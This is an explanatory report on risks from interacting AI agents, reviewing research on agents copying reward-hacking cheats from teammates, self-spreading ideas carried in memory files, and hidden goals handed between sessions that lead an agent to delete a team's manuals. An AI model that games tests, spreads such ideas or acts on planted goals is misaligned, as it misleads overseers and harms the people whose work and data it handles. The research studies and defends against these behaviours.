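# Whether AI agents that learn from each other and from information about the human world create unpredictable risks

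## What the claim says and how predictability can be measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to move a dentist's appointment, for example, opens the calendar, looks for a free afternoon, writes to the clinic, waits for the reply and changes the entry. If the clinic also uses an agent to write its reply, the two form a multi-agent system, which is a group of agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. In this case, the patient and the clinic set up their agents separately.

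Other multi-agent systems are set up deliberately, as when a software company has one agent plan a change to a program, another write it and another check it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines a multi-agent system as a computer-based system of several interacting intelligent agents that perceive their surroundings and act on their own for a time. Both the software company and the dentist's appointment fit this definition. One manager at the company can read all the messages, but probably nobody reads all the messages between patient and clinic.

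### Two ways for one agent to learn from another

Inter-agent learning means any change in one agent's behaviour caused by what another agent did, said or left behind. It happens in two very different ways.

One way agents can influence each other is through the context, which is the text a model has in front of it when it acts, such as its instructions, the pages it has retrieved and messages from other agents. If the clinic's agent writes that the only free slot is on Tuesday morning, the patient's agent changes its plan at the next step. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds to its input, don't change. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) treats this exchange, in which one agent's output becomes another's input, as the basic unit that safety research on groups ought to study. The effect can be immediate, but it normally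 ends when the context does, unless the agent has saved the information in a memory file, which holds notes from one session for it or another agent to read in a later one.

The other route is training, in which a developer collects text that agents have produced and uses it to adjust a model's weights. This is slow, but the change lasts and is present in every copy of the new model, including copies that never interacted with the agents that produced the text. Earlier test results may also no longer hold because, as Darius and colleagues point out, a model trained further on new data is not guaranteed to give the same answers to old inputs.

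A supervisor who finds a bad message in an agent's context can delete it and start again, but removing a bad habit from a model's weights may take more training. Evidence about learning through context is therefore weak evidence about learning through training, and vice versa. For example, an experiment in which agents pick up a trick from each other's messages does not show that the next generation of models will have learned it.

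### The argument, link by link

The claim is that AI agents influence one another, draw on live information about people, institutions and current events, adapt to what they find, and act quickly, often faster than the people supervising them. The claimed result is that nobody can list or forecast their risks in advance.

The argument's premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how far a behaviour spreads from agent to agent, how many actions an agent completes before a person can respond, and how much its behaviour changes when it can look things up or faces a new situation. Each of these is a matter of degree and depends on the system.

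The weak point is the "therefore", because influence, information, speed and adaptation don't by themselves make a system unpredictable. Thermostats in an open-plan office respond to live information, act within seconds, adapt to the weather and affect one another through the air they share, and a competent engineer can still predict what the building will do. To show that a system is unpredictable, somebody has to attempt the forecast and get it wrong. Listing risks and forecasting them are also separate tasks. A fire inspector can list the ways a kitchen may catch fire without knowing when a fire will happen. A record of failed forecasts could show at most that forecasting has not worked so far, which is a good deal weaker than the claim that it cannot work.

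### What "unpredictable" can mean

"Unpredictable" has at least four measurable senses, and a system can be unpredictable in one of them and quite regular in the others. None of them means "dangerous". Darius and colleagues define risk in the usual technical way, as an assessment of negative effects based on an event's probability and the size of its impact, without reference to surprise.

#### Identical runs end differently

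An agent given the same task and the same files twice may take two different paths, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Darius and colleagues call such agents probabilistic, in contrast to a deterministic agent like a simple heating controller. Repeating the run many times and reporting the spread of results is an easy but expensive way to measure this variation.

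Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 3% of its runs. Nobody can predict which runs those will be, but over 1,000 independent runs the expected number of deletions is 30, with a standard deviation of about 5. The total harm is predictable enough that an insurer could price it.

The arithmetic rests on the word "independent", and agents that read each other's work are not independent. For n runs with failure rate p, where the outcomes of any two runs have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

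√( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ] ).

With ρ at zero this gives the 5 above. With ρ at a modest 0.1 it gives about 54. The average is still 30 deletions, but a spread that wide around 30 means a lot of quiet batches and an occasional very bad one. The expected damage hasn't changed at all, and the forecast has become roughly ten times worse. (The figures are invented for illustration; how strongly real agents' errors correlate is a matter for experiment.)

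#### Small differences at the start grow

A tester can measure how sensitive outcomes are to small changes by changing one detail, such as a greeting or the order in which agents speak, while keeping everything else fixed. The tester also needs a baseline from repeated identical runs. Without one, the tester can't tell whether a difference in outcomes came from the change or from ordinary randomness.

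*Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety and fairness, reports a large effect of this kind. In systems where agents take turns, changing only their order shifted the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points for Llama 3B, a small model. The paper concludes that such a system has a distribution of accuracies across orderings rather than a single accuracy, and that the width of this distribution is itself a safety property. It also argues that better models will not remove the problem, because the effects appeared across model sizes and the coherence and consistency of more capable models make groups of them more brittle.

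Testing can still remove some of the uncertainty that this sensitivity creates. Four agents can take their turns in 24 orders, and a tester can run every one. Ten agents can take theirs in more than 3.6 million, which is too many to test in practice. Whether sensitivity matters depends on the task. If a changed greeting leads two agents to plan a completely different office lunch, the system is highly sensitive but no one is worse off. A system can also do harm without being sensitive. For example, an agent plainly instructed to erase the customer records may well erase them from any starting point.

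#### Tests of one agent fail to forecast the group

An office might use two agents. One moves old contracts into an archive folder that staff rarely open. The other saves storage by deleting files that nobody has opened for a month. Each agent does its job correctly and would pass a sensible test, but together they delete the company's old contracts.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. This rules out a general guarantee that safe agents form a safe system, but it doesn't show how often real agents combine badly, since one such pair is enough for the proof. The paper also observes that a group of agents is itself a larger agent, so testing the group as a whole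 brings back the single-agent problem on a larger scale.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the practical version of the claim, that results from single-agent tests cannot in general predict coordination failures such as deadlock, duplicated work and delay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such failures often need many exchanges to emerge and spread, so a question-and-answer test ends too soon to catch them. It recommends putting all the agents in a closed environment, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over multiple rounds.

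A group's failure alone doesn't show a group effect, however, because a single agent with the same task might have failed just as badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, distinguishes failures that are the same with or without interaction, failures that interaction makes worse, and failures that appear only because of interaction. There are also failures, such as a breach of an obligation between two parties, that cannot be defined for one party alone. To tell whether interaction made a failure worse, a researcher needs a matched run without the other parties, and the survey counts six studies that include such a comparison. Where no single-party version exists, the researcher has to keep the group and vary the relation between its members. Pierucci and colleagues propose a similar test for groups in general, in which researchers change who can see whose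 messages, the order of turns or how much the agents remember, and check whether the collective pattern also changes.

Group failures can also become predictable once someone has observed them. After one month with the archive and the cleaner, the company knows exactly what will happen the next month.

#### The failure was on nobody's list

The remaining sense looks backward. After an incident, one takes the lists of risks published before it and checks whether the incident is there.

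This is the hardest of the four to measure fairly, because the answer depends on how broad the entries are. The entry "cascading failures" covers nearly everything that can go wrong among connected machines, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to check. A stricter test would ask whether an entry was specific enough that a reader could have run a check and caught the failure beforehand. Depending on how strict the standard is, almost no failures or almost all of them count as new. Novelty is also a poor guide to harm. Agents may settle on an odd phrase that no taxonomy mentions without doing any damage, while email fraud has been on every list for decades and still costs people their savings.

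### Where the concern comes from, and how experts rate it

The concern in its present form comes largely from a February 2025 report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In it, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They named three ways a group can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors behind these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures in training and use, destabilising dynamics, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security weaknesses. Two of these factors bear directly on prediction. Network effects occur when minor changes in agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group, and destabilising dynamics are feedback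 loops among systems that adapt to each other.

"Multi-agent risks" has since become a standard entry in catalogues of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked experts to compare it with 23 other AI risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. This one had 272 experts and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts judged probability and severity only for risks within their expertise, and 109 of them (40.1%) included multi-agent risks in their expertise. The study's definition covered conflict and collusion arising from agents' incentives, as well as cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses and lack of trust arising from the structure of the system.

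The panel rated multi-agent risks as serious, but not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, a group led by dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Multi-agent risks were also not among the five that experts most often picked as a top concern. The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks by 2030 is between 5% and 10% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under the same precautions, the average probability for dangerous capabilities was 12%.

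The 5–10% figure could be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The figure could also be too low, because the questionnaire made participants rate overlapping risks separately. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. On that view, if a group of agents makes a cyberattack worse, much of the harm is counted under cyberattacks. The ratings also predate July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) discussed the breach alongside the survey's results.

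The ratings measure danger and provide almost no information about predictability. Two experts could both have given 7% even if one thought multi-agent failures were well understood and the other thought them unforeseeable. The written comments are more relevant to predictability, and they show that participants disagreed. The participant who made the catalyst argument thought that transparency could deal with inscrutable exchanges between agents, and that controls on deployed systems could deal with coordinated attacks. Another expected that millions of agents would interact in ways nobody had foreseen, and that people would lose track of them when society depended on them too heavily to switch them off and find the fault.

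## How an agent copies a shortcut from another agent's work

Programming teams are well suited to studying how one agent changes another's behaviour, because their agents routinely read each other's code. Agents are also taking on more tasks in shared codebases, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In these teams, researchers can precisely track reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

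Suppose an agent has to write a program that counts the numbers in a range that meet some condition. For one range the right answer is 2, but the tests wrongly require 3, so a correct program fails. The agent opens the team's shared record and finds a teammate's program, labelled "accepted", that returns 3 for that range and works normally elsewhere. The entry shows the agent a method that passes the tests. It also serves as a kind of permission, because the grading system accepted the code and nothing bad followed. The agent writes its own program with the same trick, and the automatic check accepts that one too. The next agent to open the record then finds two programs that cheat.

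### A faulty test and an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, staged this situation in 17 preregistered experiments, whose designs and predictions were fixed before each one began. They involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counted by working session, so an agent that works for four rounds counts four times. About 80% of the sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

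The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that alters the tests of ordinary programming problems so that no correct program can pass them all. A pass therefore shows that the agent cheated, without anyone having to guess its intentions. Vaid's instructions always forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or write code for their particular inputs. They also let it stop honestly by writing "ABORT" and explaining what was wrong.

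Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So a developer's accurate description of how grading works may be enough to prompt the first cheat in a team, even without a bad example to copy.

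Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. A team working on one of those will have more cheats in its record and more cheating afterwards, even if no agent reads the record. Later experiments avoided this problem by planting the record, and the effect of one accepted cheat was still very large. gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

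In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote an original program, so the agents copied the idea rather than the code. They copied cheats that other agents had actually written more often than cheats written by the experimenters, in 48 of 84 runs compared with 11 of 84.

Every OpenAI model in the study copied cheats, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Reading a teammate's cheat is therefore not enough by itself to cause copying.

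### Method or permission

Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the text around it to test whether agents copy because the cheat works or because the system approved it. With the "accepted" label, gpt-5.6-luna copied the cheat 96% of the time. This fell to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat from the full record, 74 when Vaid removed the labels, and 68 when Vaid kept the labels but removed the sentence explaining acceptance.

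Approval matters, but most agents kept copying without it, and open disapproval stopped only some of them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats remained in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows how to cheat, and an agent stuck on an impossible task may find that more useful than approval.

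Seeing honest work fail can lead an agent to cheat even when it has no example of cheating to copy. When agents saw only six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of them cheated, compared with none of the agents that saw an empty record.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission to cheat in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A detector trained on that activity read 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told outright that cheating was allowed. It read 0.49 when the agent saw another agent's cheat labelled as accepted, and 0.35 when the cheat had no label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result is suggestive at most.

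A purchasing task separates permission from method more cleanly, because an agent doesn't need to be shown how to pick the cheaper supplier. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models an environmental rule that made compliant suppliers cost nearly twice as much. When the only deterrents were a small fine and an unlikely audit, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. News that a peer company had been fined made many models much more compliant, raising these rates to 92% and 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, lowering compliance by a statistically significant amount in only two of the twelve models, by 41 and 28 percentage points.

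Agents also seem to be influenced more by what their teammates do than by what they argue. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat had almost no effect. With the message, 53 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 54 without it. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, reports a similar result for a finance agent that was forbidden to open a certain folder. Scripted teammates who argued for opening it lowered violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When scripted teammates switched from one position to the other, violations rose from 44% with no switches to 98% with eight. This is a security vendor's study of a single model, and Laurmaa tuned the scenario so that the agent started out undecided, which makes large swings more likely.

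The two studies differ on whether the influence is visible. Vaid's agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, but Laurmaa's agent broke the rule more than 400 times without ever mentioning a teammate. A supervisor who reads an agent's stated reasons will therefore catch peer influence in some systems and miss it in others.

### How far the cheat travelled

A copied trick would be more worrying if it became a habit. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The carry-over lived mostly in the conversation and largely disappeared with it. (Notes can carry other things across sessions, as the next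 section describes.)

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for the whole experiment and saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, one scripted agent cheated in every round, 64 scripted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 agents were live. On one problem, the share of live agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

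Cheating spread to a third of the organisation partly because agents copied each other and partly because many agents separately noticed that honest code does not pass. In a typical network, about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in the first round. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of those agents had seen no cheat. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran the experiment with six failing teammates to explain it.

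On the other problem given to the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though a scripted cheater was present there too. These agents made up a third of the network sample. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and nothing in the paper would have let a reader predict which of the two problems would show it.

### Copying between different models

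Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used tasks that no honest solution could pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used hard but solvable tasks to study whether a cheat that one model picks up in training can reach other models through ordinary teamwork.

The team, based at Meta, first created the carriers by training small open models on synthetic documents about how test software works. They then rewarded the models for passing tests that could be cheated, and the models learned to cheat. Both steps were necessary, since carriers trained with only one of them passed on almost nothing.

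A carrier then supplied 3, 5 or 10 of its passing programs to an unmodified agent working on a different task. The agent's instructions described the programs as earlier team solutions that had passed the automatic grader. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter version. They checked 400 such cases by hand and agreed with the label every time.

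The table gives the percentage of cheats for the eight models that copied most or matter most for the comparison with Vaid. The "plausible" cheat looked like reusable testing equipment, while the "crude" one was a bare command with no visible connection to the task.

| Model reading the examples | Plausible cheat, 3 examples | Plausible cheat, 10 examples | Crude cheat, 10 examples | Plausible cheat, 10 examples, after a failed first attempt |
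|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

The other six models, all open, cheated less than 1% of the time after seeing 10 examples of either cheat. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a trick only because it cannot recognise or reproduce it. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, never copied the plausible cheat from code. But it produced a cheat on 41% of problems when a carrier wrote a plan in plain English and revised it after each failure. Every model in the planning experiment cheated at least occasionally under that carrier's plans, and almost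 never under an honest planner's. A company that screened shared code but not shared advice would miss cheats that spread this way.

To see what happens after the agent carrying the cheats leaves, Hu and colleagues arranged six agents in a chain, all based on the same model. Each read only the passing programs of the agent before it. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the cheats' share. On hard tasks, which the model solved honestly in no more than half its attempts, the cheats persisted in several chains.

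With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cheats became more common and also changed. Agents added comments justifying the crude command, and these justifications became more frequent and more persuasive as the chain went on, though no one had asked for better arguments. Other agents copied the cheat far more often from the sixth agent's programs than from the original carrier's. With 10 examples, the sixth agent's programs raised copying by Qwen3-235B from 16% to 87% and by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15% to 83%. This is probably the most awkward finding in either study for forecasting, because a test of the original cheat would have given a badly misleading estimate of what later versions could do.

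### Why the two studies rank models differently

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied the shortcut and the Claude model refused. In the first-attempt columns of the table, however, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two Gemini models have among the highest shortcut rates, while GPT-5.5's is close to zero. The results differ partly because the studies have no commercial model in common. Rates can also change greatly within a model family. Hu and colleagues report 85% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17% for Claude Opus 5, and Vaid tested the later Opus 5.5.

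The situations also differ because Vaid's agents could run the tests before submitting, so they knew that honest code was failing. The agents in the first-attempt experiments had no such feedback. When these agents received an error report after a failed attempt, GPT-5.5 cheated on 25% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 18%. These figures have wide margins of error and exclude every problem that a model passed at the first attempt, even by cheating. Still, most of the gap between the two models is gone after the error report.

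The studies also gave their agents different instructions. Vaid prohibited the cheat and offered the ABORT exit, while the copying agents in the Meta study had neither a rule nor an exit. Zhong and colleagues tested older models and found that stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. In a harder set of tasks, an option to stop and flag the problem for a person cut it from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions can therefore easily change how models rank, but they don't explain this reversal. The exit reduced cheating most in OpenAI's models, and those are the ones that cheated in Vaid's study even with an exit.

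The kind of cheat available may explain more. Vaid's problems have one wrong expected value, so a program can pass by treating that case specially. The plausible cheat in the Meta study is to interfere with the testing equipment. Zhong and colleagues found that, on comparable problems with one wrong value, OpenAI's models mostly treated the test case specially, whereas Claude models mostly altered the tests. If newer models have kept those habits, Vaid's problems allowed the kind of cheat that OpenAI models already tended to use, and the Meta study allowed the kind that Claude models tended to use. Nobody has tested this directly.

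Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test every time, so inability probably doesn't explain its results. For the other models, a low copying rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict a low rate in the other. A company choosing a model based on either ranking would need to know which of the two settings its office resembles.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a few cheats will grow into many. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing programs that one agent hands to the next. Their theorem states that, as long as x is small, the share in the following round is approximately R times x, where

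R = k · θ₁ / u₀.

Here k is the number of earlier programs each agent reads, θ₁ is the probability that an attempt produces a cheat when exactly one of those programs is a cheat, and u₀ is the probability that an attempt passes when none of them is a cheat. A small share of cheats grows if the propagation factor, R, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If a small share x of the available programs are cheats, an agent that reads k of them has a probability of about k · x of seeing one. An agent that sees one cheats with probability θ₁, so about k · x · θ₁ of all attempts become new cheats. Failed programs are not handed on. Nearly all the programs that are handed on come from ordinary passes, which make up a share u₀ of all attempts. Dividing the new cheats by the ordinary passes gives the new share of cheats among the available programs, about k · x · θ₁ / u₀.

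In an invented example, each agent on a team reads five programs and cheats 4% of the time after seeing one cheat, so k · θ₁ is 0.2. On easy tasks, where 40% of attempts pass honestly, R is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If 2% of the shared programs are cheats, the share falls to about 1% in the next round and 0.5% in the one after. On hard tasks, where only 10% of attempts pass honestly, R is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and the share grows from 2% to about 4% and then 8%. The agents are equally likely to cheat after seeing a cheat in both cases, but the hard tasks produce fewer honest programs to dilute the cheats.

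The formula's predictions matched real chains reasonably well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with justifications, and below 1 when they came without. In those hard-task chains, cheating increased as the justifications spread. R was below 1 for the same model on the full task set and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and the cheats died out.

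In another test, the researchers added ready-made programs that had passed the stricter tests to the supply of candidates. The theory predicted that cheating would decline once these programs made up more than about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. The prediction relied on inputs estimated from the late part of an earlier run of the same kind of chain. Still, the result shows that the spread of copying can follow a simple law closely enough for engineers to use.

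The theorem needs several assumptions, and real teams will break most of them:

- It assumes that no agent cheats without an example. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that 13 leading models, working on multi-step tasks with tools, exploited shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. With even 1% spontaneous cheating and 40% honest passes, cheats make up about 2.4% of the shared programs before any copying starts. An R below 1 then keeps cheating low but never removes it.
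- It assumes that each agent draws its examples independently and at random. Real agents read the same popular files or the same few neighbours, so exposure comes in clumps.
- It assumes that an agent's response to a given number of cheats stays the same from round to round. The Gemini chains broke this as the justifications improved, and a changed label or a warning breaks it too.
- It describes the average behaviour of a large supply of programs. In a small team, chance can wipe out a growing cheat.

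Hu and colleagues note that even when R is below 1, cheating can still spread from a larger starting share, because agents that see several cheats may respond much more strongly than agents that see one.

The theorem does not apply to Vaid's problems, because no correct program could pass their tests. That makes u₀ zero, and the formula divides by u₀. Every accepted program in those records was a cheat, so Vaid's rates are close to the worst case. A team whose tests are mostly sound should expect considerably lower rates.

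### Warnings and code review

Honest agents can slow the copying if they give warnings early and where other agents will heed them. When the cheat in the record was not labeled, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

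Vaid reports that 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, as a note explaining why an honest agent had given up made almost no difference when it appeared in the record above that agent's code (78 of 84 agents copied, compared with 81 without it). Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then.

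Code review tries to keep cheats out of the work that agents share. Hu and colleagues tested two versions. Asking an agent to audit its own program before submitting it reduced cheating in every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Using a separate agent as the reviewer worked better and blocked most cheats. When the reviewer could send a rejected program back for another attempt, several models in that role let through no cheats or almost none. Telling the reviewer that a program had passed the automatic tests made most reviewers worse, because the pass made the cheat seem more credible.

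In the theory, a reviewer that accepts a share a_H of the cheats and a share a_N of the other passing programs changes the propagation factor from R to R · a_H / a_N. Review therefore lowers the factor only if it accepts a smaller share of the cheats than of the other programs. For the invented team with R = 2, a reviewer that accepts 30% of cheats and 90% of the other programs lowers the factor to about 0.67, and the cheating fades. A stricter reviewer that accepts 30% of both leaves the factor at 2, so the cheating keeps spreading.

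The calculation assumes that agents cannot see rejected programs. In Vaid's reviewer experiment, rejected programs stayed in the record with their labels, and about a third of the agents cheated after reading them. Deleting rejected cheats is the obvious improvement, although Vaid lists it as a question for future research.

Hu and colleagues found that even reviewers that let through almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. The team loses that work, and later agents have fewer genuine solutions to learn from. By the same formula, this makes any cheat that gets past the reviewer more likely to spread.

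## How goals and habits outlast a session through memory and training

In Vaid's experiments, copied cheating mostly faded when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. But those notes covered a single programming problem, and notes can cover much more. Developers can also train the next model on text that agents have written. Either way, an agent can influence others after its session ends.

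Memory is the simpler channel. Many agent products include a memory file, which the software loads into the agent's context at the start of every session. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies records in this file that one supplier always delivers late. A month later, a new session starts with the same model but none of the old conversation. The agent reads the note along with its instructions and avoids the supplier, though it usually can't check who wrote the note or why. A bad instruction would reach the new session in the same way.

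### Ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far an idea can spread among agents when adopting it includes passing it on. They used an automated search to produce such ideas and tried them in two settings.

The first was a team of six agents working on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. At the end, every agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model scored each file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly argued for the idea.

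Two of the ideas were mostly benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (world dominance by one country and AI supremacy over humans). The harmful ideas generally spread less. AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Converted Gemini agents dropped their assigned work and often discussed how to convert or exclude the remaining teammates. An agent probed the cloud system that hosted it in only 1 of 20 trials. When the first agent could reach just one teammate, who then had to persuade the others, the idea usually spread no further.

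The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchanged messages, the software wiped their contexts, and a converted agent, with only its files to remind it of the idea, then met a new one. Some ideas called for an action, from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's documents. How well an idea survived depended heavily on where the agent had stored it. Agents converted the next agent in 55% of attempts when they had saved the idea in a file that the software loads automatically, but in only 17% when they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought the idea up.

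These rates give a propagation factor like the one for copied cheats. An agent that meets n new agents and converts each with probability p produces n · p converts on average, so the number of converts grows if n is above 1/p. That takes two meetings at a rate of 55% and six at 17%. Such ideas should spread less easily in real networks than these figures imply, because the researchers had selected the ideas for their ability to spread, tested them mainly on two fairly susceptible models, and used agents with little else to do.

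Some ideas kept spreading at the same rate while losing their original content. One began as a claim about American dominance and, several meetings later, had become a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how many agents would adopt an idea without predicting what they would end up believing.

Resistance varied between models in ways that ability alone doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action ideas even when they were in its own startup file, and it warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action ideas as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

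Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's startup instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The warning still worked when the researchers searched again for ideas that could get past it, and warned agents often persuaded the other agent to delete the idea. Giving agents a coding task also reduced the spread, mainly because busy agents forgot to pass the idea on. In a simulated social network, where agents trusted strangers less, the search found no idea that could spread through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. They found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

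They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. A self-spreading idea is hard to produce and may not work on other models, and anyone who wants to reach many agents on an open network can post a lot instead. They expect the risk to grow inside companies, where an agent with special permissions may be reachable only through several others. Removing the idea could also be difficult, since a few converted agents left in place could convert the rest again.

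The verdict fits the evidence for ideas that include a request to be copied. A warned agent can recognise that request, but a harmful note doesn't have to contain one.

### Goals that wait for an opportunity

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied these less conspicuous notes in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They call an agent misaligned if it pursues a goal that its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. They asked whether a misaligned agent that cannot act on its goal will pass the goal on to a later agent that can.

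Each run had two sessions, connected only by a memory file. In one scenario, the first agent's instructions led it to regard a folder of company documents as a security threat that somebody should delete. Its task was read-only, so it could not delete anything, and it wrote a note to the memory file. The second agent had ordinary instructions and an unrelated task that included permission to delete files. It read the note, found the folder and deleted the team's only copy of its operating manuals.

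The researchers built 20 such scenarios and ran each one eight times on 11 models. A run counted as a success only if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried out the specified action. 58% of runs succeeded when the first agent's instructions stated the bad goal outright, and 18% succeeded when they described only what the agent valued, without stating a goal or mentioning leaving notes. Both figures combine results from ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because safety filters blocked most of its scenarios. With the values-only instructions, success rates ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had neutral instructions, the harmful action never happened.

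For every model and scenario, the researchers used an automated search to look for instructions that would produce the behaviour, then measured how reliably the best ones worked. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use, and the researchers present their result only as proof that the behaviour exists. The differences between models also partly reflect how well the search happened to go for each.

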